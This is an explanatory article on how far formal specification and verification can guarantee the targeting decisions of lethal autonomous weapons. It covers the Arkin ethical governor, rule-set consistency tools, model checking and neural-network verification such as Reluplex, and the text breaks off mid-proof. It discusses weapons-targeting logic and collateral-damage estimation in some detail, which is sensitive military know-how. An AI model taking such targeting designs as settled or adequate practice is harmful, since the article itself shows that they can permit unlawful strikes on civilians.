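# Rule-based and learned decision policies for lethal autonomous weapons: what formal specification can and cannot guarantee

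## What a weapon's decision policy is and what a guarantee says about it

A lethal autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets on its own after a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), gives the usual definition: after activation, such a weapon "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. To engage a target is to apply force to it. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and call off the attack, as long as it needs no further input to carry the attack out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a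 general "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

A weapon can meet this definition without any artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted. It searches, tracks, evaluates threats and fires with no operator input during the engagement. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this broad usage the standard view and contrasts it with a demanding view, which requires a much richer capacity. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence once required that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction",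 which let it state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The boundary of the standard view is also disputed. The ICRC counts a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, while many in the United Nations expert group on the subject do not. Sari explains that mines are excluded because they only react to whatever sets them off and do not choose between possible targets.

That expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee. Its characterization of lethal autonomous weapons is close to the American definition but adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that falling debris from an intercepted target could satisfy this clause. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's own session, the chair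 noted that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also said that it covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a class, but not one sent against a specific formation that the attacking personnel have identified themselves. None of this is yet a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

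### Written and trained policies

A weapon's decision policy is a function π that maps the current sensor reading x and the stored memory m to an action a = π(x, m). A mine's only actions are to detonate and to do nothing, while an armed drone's include every turn, every wait and every release of a weapon.

The policy covers only the last part of the targeting process. In NATO's deliberate targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, staff find candidate targets, check the intelligence behind them, review whether each is lawful to attack, rank them and then pass them to the units that will strike. With an autonomous weapon, people choose a category of target and an area, and the weapon searches the area and attacks whatever it matches to that category. Much of the judgement that goes into an ordinary attack therefore either happens before activation or has to be built into the policy in advance.

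People write a rule-based policy as explicit conditions and actions, for example as a flowchart. Each condition is a predicate, a yes-or-no test such as "a medical facility is nearby". A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or by trial and error, usually in simulation. It is usually a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers that an algorithm tunes until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the conditions, and usually nobody can work them out from the numbers afterwards.

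Engineers can freeze a learned policy's network before the weapon enters service, which makes the policy as fixed as a rule-based one. Systems that keep changing after activation are a special case. The ICRC singles out such change as a reason why a weapon's effects might escape its user's control. Lundgren and Wood think these systems almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces require.

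Rule-based policies are attractive because people can inspect them. A lawyer or a commander can read a flowchart and find the box that forbids fire near a hospital. Learned policies may perform better, especially at recognising things that people can identify on sight but cannot define. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued that more accurate recognition could reduce misidentification, which it called the leading cause of inadvertent engagements, and so reduce civilian casualties.

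Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, are more worried about trained models, which they describe as opaque and brittle. A brittle model's behaviour becomes much less reliable in conditions that its training data did not cover. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They describe conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive. The promises of both rule-based and learned policies need evidence, because a readable rule can depend on a predicate that no sensor can evaluate, and a policy with an excellent average score can still make a rare and terrible error.

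### Perception and decision

Perception turns raw signals into a description, such as a vehicle's type and location with a level of confidence, and decision turns that description into an action. Engineers can write either part by hand or train it on data.

| | Written decision | Trained decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Written perception** | A mine that detonates above a set pressure; a gun that fires when its radar shows a fast object on a collision course | Conventional radar processing supplies positions and speeds; a trained network assigns interceptors to incoming aircraft |
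| **Trained perception** | A neural network labels the objects in a camera image; a flowchart determines whether the weapon may fire | A single network takes in camera images and puts out steering and firing commands |

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s that attacks radars, belongs with the mine and the gun. According to Sari, it searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further confirmation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite it as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking functions make it predictable. An engineer can predict how the Harpy will respond to a given signal, but the library contains no information about who is standing next to the transmitter.

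Safety claims are most easily mistaken when a trained recognition network supplies the input to written rules. A proof that the rules never permit the weapon to fire without a positive identification does not cover the network that makes the identification, which may classify a school bus as an armoured carrier with high confidence. Nor does measuring the network's error rate establish how the rules handle its errors.

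### The duties that a policy has to respect

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the three basic duties. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari points out that proportionality arises only for an attack on a military objective, so verification has to come first. How far a machine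 can carry out any of these duties is contested, and the ICRC holds that all three presuppose human judgement in context.

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and how a force may use weapons in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law and can change between missions. NATO's reviewers check whether a target is lawful and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement in force.

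### A flowchart with five boxes

Take a hypothetical weapon that defends the ground around a military base. It has a camera with a recognition system, a receiver for the identification signals of friendly forces, and a stored map. Its designers allow it to fire at an object only if all five of these conditions are true:

1. The object is inside the assigned zone.
2. The recognition system identifies it as a military target with confidence above a threshold, say 0.95.
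3. The object is not friendly.
4. No protected site, such as a hospital, lies within 300 metres of it.
5. The people in or with it are not surrendering.

In symbols, the weapon fires if and only if Z ∧ (c > 0.95) ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬U, where Z stands for "in the zone", c for the confidence, F for "friendly", P for "protected site nearby" and U for "surrendering". The five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the weapon fires in exactly one of them. A careful reader can check all 32 in a few minutes.

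The boxes look alike on paper, but their tests rely on different things. The zone test compares coordinates with a stored boundary. The friendly test depends on a working transmitter at the other end, so it cannot distinguish an enemy vehicle from a farmer's lorry if neither has one. The test for protected sites is only as accurate as the map. If the identification test relies on a neural network, the design is mixed, with trained perception under written rules.

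It is hard to name a sensor that would detect surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not put wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, as well as civilians, at significant risk of unlawful attack.

### The form of a guarantee

A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must or must never do. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) surveys the formal languages engineers use to write specifications. Many of these are temporal logics, which add operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. In computer science, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.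 For the area-defence weapon, a safety property might be □(P → ¬fire), meaning that whenever a protected site is nearby, the weapon does not fire. A weapon that never fires satisfies this property. The Department of Defense guards against a similar reading of its own language by stating that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

A formal guarantee has the following general form: for every input in a stated set, if the stated assumptions hold, the output satisfies the specification. Or, with X for the set of inputs, A for the assumptions and φ for the specification,

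∀x ∈ X: A(x) ⇒ φ(x, π(x)).

If the policy has a memory, x stands for a whole history of readings. A guarantee of this kind covers every x, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a statistical claim limits how often errors occur under given conditions. Aviation authorities often use statistical claims, as Sogokon and colleagues note, and count deaths per 100,000 flight hours. The guarantee is also an "if" statement, so when one of its assumptions is false, it is true no matter what the weapon does and places no limit on the weapon's behavior.

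In the fourth box's example, X is the set of all possible sensor readings. Assume that the map lists every protected site and that the measured distance is never off by more than 10 metres. The weapon fires only when the measured distance exceeds 300 metres, so the true distance exceeds 290. The designers can therefore guarantee that the weapon never fires at an object within 290 metres of a protected site, but only if the map is complete.

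### Three questions for any guarantee

Sogokon and colleagues describe a case from civil aviation that illustrates the limits of such a proof. Webster and colleagues wanted to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows the British Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. They formalised three short passages, including the duty to turn right when two aircraft approach head-on. They then tested a model of the aircraft against the formulas using a model checker, a program that searches through the possible behaviours of a mathematical model. A proof of this kind establishes only that the model satisfies the formulas, so a guarantee about the aircraft also depends on the formulas meaning what the English text meant and on the model behaving like the aircraft.

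Does the system meet the specification? Answering this is verification, and here mathematics is at home. For the five boxes it takes 32 rows.

A formal specification may not express what people wanted. Sogokon and colleagues give an example from road traffic, where the law requires drivers to exercise reasonable care. The company Mobileye replaced this phrase with five mathematically defined rules, including one for the minimum safe distance between vehicles. Critics replied that the rules ensure that the automated car does not cause an accident, not that it avoids accidents altogether. A car could provably satisfy the rules and still disappoint someone who wanted fewer crashes. The area-defence weapon's specification has the same weakness. It substitutes "confidence above 0.95" for "verified as a military objective" and "300 metres" for a judgement about expected harm, and logic alone cannot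 justify either substitution.

The assumptions behind a specification may not hold in the field. Sogokon and colleagues relay other researchers' advice to write assumptions about the environment into the specification as a contract, because an autonomous vehicle's surroundings are uncertain and hard to model. In war, the enemy has every reason to violate those assumptions. They can also fail without anyone intending it. The ICRC's working paper describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A weapon that attacks the bus may have executed its code correctly. The Department of Defense could still call this a failure, because its definition of the term lists unanticipated battlefield situations alongside software coding errors. For a learned policy, this problem usually takes the form of distribution shift, a difference between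 the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Validation, the work of showing that the specification and system serve their purpose in the real setting, has to address both such cases and the question of what people wanted.

The ICRC also states its legal requirement in "for every" terms. Before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of use, allowing for foreseeable changes. This requirement covers situations in the world, but a proof about the policy covers only those in which the proof's assumptions are true. Sari doubts that anyone can ensure lawfulness at activation. He reads the duty to verify as applying to the particular person or object under attack and remaining unfulfilled until the weapon has singled out that target. By then, part of the checking has been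 left to the machine.

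## What can be proved about hand-written rules

The ethical governor is a set of written rules that determines whether an autonomous weapon may use lethal force. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the machinery that carries them out, and it allows a lethal action only if the proposal passes every test. In the prototype, the underlying software proposes to attack every enemy target it recognises, so all restraint comes from the governor. Its rules are explicit enough to follow line by line, so it is a good case for studying what can be proved about hand-written rules.

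### From sensor readings to a decision to fire

The governor depends on a separate perception system, which gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission, and a target whose λ is below τ is not eligible for attack. In every cycle, an evidence generator combines this result with map data and mission orders to produce a new list of assertions, such as "target discriminated" (recognised with enough certainty), "target within kill zone" and "target near a cultural landmark". The later tests use only these assertions, so if τ is 0.95, they treat certainties of 0.951 and 0.999 the same.

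The governor compares the assertions with stored constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and require the weapon to attack something, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". The legal prohibitions stay in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission, while the orders for a particular mission go into a short-term memory.

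The tests run in a fixed order. A commander must have authorised lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have accepted responsibility. If the target also counts as discriminated, the program evaluates the active prohibitions, all of which must come out false. It then evaluates the obligations, at least one of which must come out true. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain this last requirement: it is not enough that an attack is permissible, and an obligation is the sole justification for lethal force. The operator has to accept each obligation by ticking a box before the mission. With D for "discriminated", K₁ to Kₙ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ for the obligations, the weapon can fire only if

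D ∧ ¬K₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Kₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ).

If a target passes these tests, the program searches for a way to attack it. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and considers the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards any position that violates a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates "carnage", a total of casualties and structural damage, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

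A table sets the maximum collateral damage the weapon may cause at each level of military necessity: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The designers describe these values as purely hypothetical. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, doubts that any known governor could make the inference that a real judgement of proportionality requires.

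The search finds the least harmful release position for a given weapon, but it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, without calculating whether a smaller one would do less damage. The published pseudocode also seems to contain an error. After trying every position, it compares the carnage at the last position, rather than the lowest carnage found, with the acceptable level. As written, it can therefore reject a weapon that has an acceptable release position. The working program may not contain this error, but people easily overlook such errors and an exhaustive check finds them.

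If any test fails, the program suppresses the attack, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the planning software receives the constraint responsible. Some of this behaviour is easy to prove. The program enters the branch containing the attack instruction only when all active prohibitions are false, so no run can reach that instruction while the recorded assertions make a prohibition true. This holds for every combination of assertions, including those nobody anticipated.

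### When evidence is missing

Missing evidence has opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. If no assertion establishes an obligation, the weapon holds its fire. But the ban on attacks near a cultural landmark has the form "target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark". If the map omits a cemetery and no sensor detects it, the second condition is false, so the whole prohibition is false and does not block the attack. The designers describe no special treatment for missing evidence, and the prototype's two-valued logic cannot represent "unknown".

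Under this convention, which logicians call the closed-world assumption, anything the records do not show to be true counts as false. Arkin and colleagues use the same phrase for a more reassuring idea, that engineers can know and perhaps inspect everything the robot believes. Both can be true of the same machine. The governor could permit a strike on a cemetery because its memory held no record of one, and an inspector could later examine that memory and confirm that the record was missing.

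The wording of a predicate determines whether missing information permits or blocks an attack. Another rule forbids attacks outside the mission boundary. If programmers write its condition as "NOT target within kill zone", a missing assertion makes the condition true and the rule blocks the attack. They could rewrite the landmark rule the same way, with a predicate such as "area confirmed clear of landmarks", but a weapon with an incomplete map would then rarely fire. Both versions are logically sound, so someone has to choose between them by deciding whether it is worse to attack wrongly or to hold fire wrongly.

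Some newer rules of engagement are more cautious. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten that constrain a language model in charge of checkpoint security. Suspicion that noncombatants are present is enough to limit the system to observing and reporting, and it defaults to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. These rules reduce the evidence needed to protect civilians, but some is still needed, because a civilian's presence won't be suspected if no sensor detects them.

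The governor's designers made a major assumption in their research, that machines can discriminate targets accurately, with sound measures of uncertainty, despite the fog of war. They believed that this would eventually be possible and left open which methods would weigh the evidence. Any guarantee about the rules depends on this assumption. The assumption is also too narrow, because it concerns the recognition of targets, while the constraints refer to hospitals, cultural sites and people who have surrendered.

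### Two simulated missions

The designers tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator, and described two missions in detail. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs patrols two kill zones. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The area contains no known high-priority targets, so the military necessity is 2, which allows only low collateral damage.

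In the first mission, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone, but the evidence generator also records that they are near a cultural landmark, the cemetery. The prohibition therefore applies, and the governor suppresses the attack. In the second mission, a convoy is passing between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys creates an obligation to attack it. The search rejects a release position from which the GBU-12 would damage the hospital, then finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

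In the taxi example, the bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while the Hellfire missile is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet. The designers invented these figures. The algorithm considers the bomb first and stops when it finds an acceptable position, so it never checks whether the missile could have spared the taxi.

These runs show that the parts of the program work together. Assertions reach the right constraints, a prohibition that evaluates to true stops an attack, and the search accounts for blast radii. But the designers placed the cemetery and the hospital in the scene and had the aircraft recognise the enemy both times, so the runs do not test perception. They also follow only two paths through the rules. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude in their survey of the field, *Formal Specification and Verification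 of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

Simulation can also miss hardware limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a specialist workshop, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers checked 20 requirements using a mix of proof and monitoring during operation. Experiments on a physical testbed then revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

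### Gaps and contradictions

Analysts can find some faults in a rule set without running it. A rule set is complete if it assigns an action to every combination of truth values for its predicates, and consistent if it never requires two incompatible actions at once. The five-box flowchart for the area-defence weapon is both, since it prescribes firing in one of its 32 cases and holding fire in the other 31.

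An order to return fire at anyone who shoots at the base adds a sixth predicate, which doubles the table to 64 rows. The order requires the weapon to fire in the 32 rows where someone is shooting at the base, but the five boxes allow it to fire in only one of them. The rules contradict each other in the other 31, including all 16 in which the shots come from near a protected site. The governor would still reach a decision, because it checks prohibitions first and they override any obligation. This priority is sensible, but it can hide the contradiction from the commander who issued the order.

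Software can now look for such faults in much longer rule books. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks rules written in near-English, in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...". The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for rules that always conflict, rules that conflict only in certain situations, redundant rules, and rules so strict that the system cannot do its job. Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped to identify 40 faults. The case studies are civilian. In one, a smoke alarm sounds while a person who has not agreed to an emergency call is lying on the floor, and one rule blocks the response that another requires.

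*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a patient-monitoring system. When a patient's consent changes during outdoor tracking, one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it to continue, so the controller blocks. Such a conflict could arise in a weapon halfway through an engagement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that analyses all the rules together, which can reveal conflicts that no single rule contains. The paper concludes that a compliant system is not feasible if designers never reach a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

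LEGOS-SLEEC can also detect rules that are too weak, but someone must first describe the harm. The tool then looks for a situation in which that harm occurs even though the system obeys every rule. It cannot check for a harm that nobody on the team thought of.

Translating rules into logic introduces new mistakes, often through the word "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Earlier formalisations replaced "unless" with "or", so the rule became "the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or the user is distressed". This is true whenever the user is distressed, even if the curtains stay shut, whereas distress was meant to make the robot open them. The remedy is a fixed structure in which each exception names its own action. Rules of engagement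 can also contain exceptions to exceptions.

A correct translation can have unwelcome results too. Shea-Blymyer (2020) argues in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about duties, and uses a deontic logic, which has operators for what an agent ought to do. The paper applies this logic to Mobileye's safety rules for automated cars and derives undesirable consequences from well-posed rules. The governor's prototype, by contrast, uses ordinary propositional logic, in which an "obligation" is only a yes-or-no condition with a label.

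### Counting the cases

With forty predicates instead of five, the table grows from 32 rows to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a million rows a second would need almost 13 days to check them all, and with sixty predicates it would need more than 36,000 years. Memory adds to this growth, which engineers call state explosion. If a policy stores the last three values of each of forty predicates, its memory can be in 2¹²⁰ states, roughly a 1 followed by 36 zeros.

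Symbolic methods get around much of it by working on formulas instead of listing cases. To prove that the five-box weapon never fires near a protected site, a program looks for values that satisfy the firing rule and P at the same time:

Z ∧ (c > 0.95) ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬U ∧ P.

Nothing can satisfy both P and ¬P, so no such case exists. Adding 35 more boxes would not lengthen the argument. A related technique, the binary decision diagram, stores a set of cases as a branching graph. A graph with forty branching points can represent a rule that requires forty conditions to be true together. Other rules, particularly those that involve arithmetic, compress far less well.

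A table of cases also leaves out time, which model checking takes into account. The checker starts from the initial states of a model, follows every step that the weapon and its surroundings could take, and continues until it finds no new states. It then either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. Suppose the area-defence weapon checks its boxes, aims, and then fires, and the property is □(P → ¬fire). In one counterexample, a vehicle is 310 metres from a hospital when all five boxes pass. The vehicle drives 20 metres closer while the gun turns, and the gun fires at it when it is 290 metres from the hospital. The boxes worked as written, but the design needs a second check at the moment of firing. The engineers can add it and run the checker again.

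*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for behaviour trees, a popular format for writing robot controllers by hand. The robot runs through the tree from its root at every tick of a clock. Some nodes test a condition or perform an action, while others determine what runs next. A sequence node, for example, goes through its branches until one fails. The paper illustrates the method with a drone that flies to changing goals on a 20-by-20 grid. The positions of the drone and the goal alone can combine in 160,000 ways. Five possible values for the current action and a yes-or-no variable for new goals bring this toy example to 1.6 million combinations.

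A naive translation of a tree with 100 nodes needs over 100 steps for each tick. BehaVerify computes the result of a whole tick in one step, which shortens the search considerably. Serbinowska and colleagues report a comparison with another tool on trees of up to 2,055 nodes. When they recreated a drone controller from the literature, they found that it violated a battery-priority rule, a violation nobody had reported before.

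These results concern finite models, in which every variable has a limited range and the surroundings do not change during a time step. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves less than two metres during a step of a tenth of a second, which a safety margin can absorb, but 33 metres during a two-second step.

### Proofs about what an agent believes

A hand-written policy can also be a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, such as "path clear". GWENDOLEN, a language for writing such agents, comes with a model checker called AJPF. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run in operation, so nobody has to show that a separate model behaves like the software. The paper's example property is that the agent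 will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A faulty position sensor could cause that belief wherever the agent actually is.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that selects plans according to a given ethical policy, and formally verified that it chooses, "to the best of its beliefs", the most ethical plan available. The proof assumes the policy rather than justifying it, and compares only the plans that the agent has. For a weapon, the most important limit is that the guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent has wrongly recorded a building as empty, its highest-ranked plan may kill everyone inside without contradicting the theorem.

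Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, in which only one plan could apply. The claim that only one plan could apply seems inconsistent with a theorem about choosing among available plans. The objection about foreseen contexts is sound, since an ethical policy can rank plans only by the considerations that somebody wrote into it.

An earlier experiment illustrates the difference between beliefs and events. In its original form, a small physical robot headed for a target but intervened if a "human", played by another robot, was about to fall into a hole. The rescuer always succeeded with one human. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid because the checker needed a finite number of states.

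They could not prove that the humans never fall in, since the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove this for each human h:

□(B(danger(h)) ∧ B(path_to(h))) → □¬B(fallen(h)),

where B means "the robot believes". If the robot always believes that h is in danger and that it has a safe path to h, it never believes that h has fallen in. Strictly, the formula as printed has "always" in front of the first part, which makes it weaker than a promise about each separate emergency. The researchers' own explanation suggests that they meant the stronger promise, so this is a formula whose English gloss and symbols a reader should compare.

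The result also depended partly on the layout. On this grid, the robot never had to abandon someone it could have reached, even with two people in danger at once, because whenever both humans moved together, the hole blocked the way to the second. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the robot's first move, which always took it to the same far corner. A robot that picked at random among equally good squares would have produced a different outcome. The physical robots used another scoring method, so their success rates do not directly test the theorem. However, noise and starting positions affected those rates, and a grid with exact positions and one starting layout cannot represent either effect.

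*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that inspectable, symbolic components make a robot's executive decisions. It cites a proof that an aircraft's agent always obeys the British Rules of the Air. This appears to be the proof by Webster and colleagues, which covered only three short passages of the rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* agrees that symbolic decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, but adds that machine learning typically scales better and that the assurance of autonomous systems remains an unsolved problem. Researchers also have not settled which ethical properties to prove. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting values from stakeholders cannot guarantee a correct system, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

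### Correct rules with wrong inputs

Suppose a team has proved the five-box flowchart correct in all 32 cases, and each predicate independently gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. All five are right with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904. In about 9.6% of cases, at least one answer is wrong, and the proof does not establish whether the resulting action suits the real situation. With forty such predicates, at least one is wrong in 55% of cases.

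Most of these errors do not cause a wrongful attack. The weapon fires only if all five conditions test as true, so one wrong answer about a legitimate target makes it hold its fire, which happens in 9.6% of such encounters. The dangerous error is to judge a condition met when it is not. If an object meets every condition except that it stands near a hospital, the weapon fires when the map test gives the wrong answer and the other four tests are correct, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 1.8%. If the people in it are also surrendering, two tests must be wrong together, and the probability drops to about 0.04%. The flowchart therefore offers some protection against bad perception when more than one condition is unmet.

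That protection depends on the tests failing independently, but real errors often have a common cause. Smoke, jamming or an outdated database can make several tests fail at once. If the same smoke hides both the hospital and the white flag in 2% of cases, the probability of a wrongful attack in the second example rises to almost 1.9%, fifty times the earlier figure.

The governor recomputes its evidence in every cycle, so the risk of a wrongful decision to fire grows the longer the weapon watches the object near the hospital. If the errors are independent from one cycle to the next, the probability of at least one such decision passes one half after 38 cycles. This overstates the risk for many sensors, because in practice a sensor that is right about a hospital tends to stay right. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring the same answer several times in a row, but the policy must then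 remember earlier answers, which gives the model checker more states to search.

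## What can be proved about trained neural networks

In the area-defence weapon, a neural network may supply the answer to the second box, and in other designs a network chooses the action itself. Either way, the network is a mathematical function that its designers know exactly. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. Anyone who has the weights and constants can calculate the output for a given input by hand, given enough time.

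However, a guarantee has to cover every input in a set, and knowing the weights does little to help prove one. Unlike the five-box flowchart, a network has no separate box for hospitals. Its response to hospitals depends on thousands or millions of weights, each of which also affects its response to everything else.

### Two cases for every unit

The usual choice for the simple function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive, and passes z on unchanged. When z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. For any fixed set of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard software can quickly find its highest value over a range of inputs. But different inputs activate different units. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of active and inactive units, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

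A network with two units shows how verification works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose a designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second unit, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which would require each input to exceed the other by 1.

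Splitting into cases removes this impossible combination. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases y is at most 1, so the true maximum is 1 and the property holds. Much of the research on verifying networks is about getting tight bounds with as few splits as possible.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early success is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers had stored the policy in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes and worried that it would not fit in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and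 five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, because faults can lie between the tested points. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks a stated property. It represents each ReLU as two variables, one for its input and one for its output, whose values may temporarily not match the ReLU function during the search. Reluplex repairs these mismatches and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often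 determined the state of all the others. If the program rules out every case, the property holds.

The researchers checked ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
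| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advisory is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advisory is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

One of the two false properties, the last in the table, revealed a fault in the network. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The other property, which failed on 35 networks, was a poor specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to continue even when the intruder is far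 away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. They could use the lookup table to identify the first failure as an error, but they had to judge the second themselves. A weapon's designers would have no table of correct decisions to compare a network with.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One run of the network is enough to confirm a suspected violation, but finding one may require a very long search.

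Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic problem about formulas such as "(a or b or not c) and (b or c or d)". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. A network can imitate such a formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU handles each clause:

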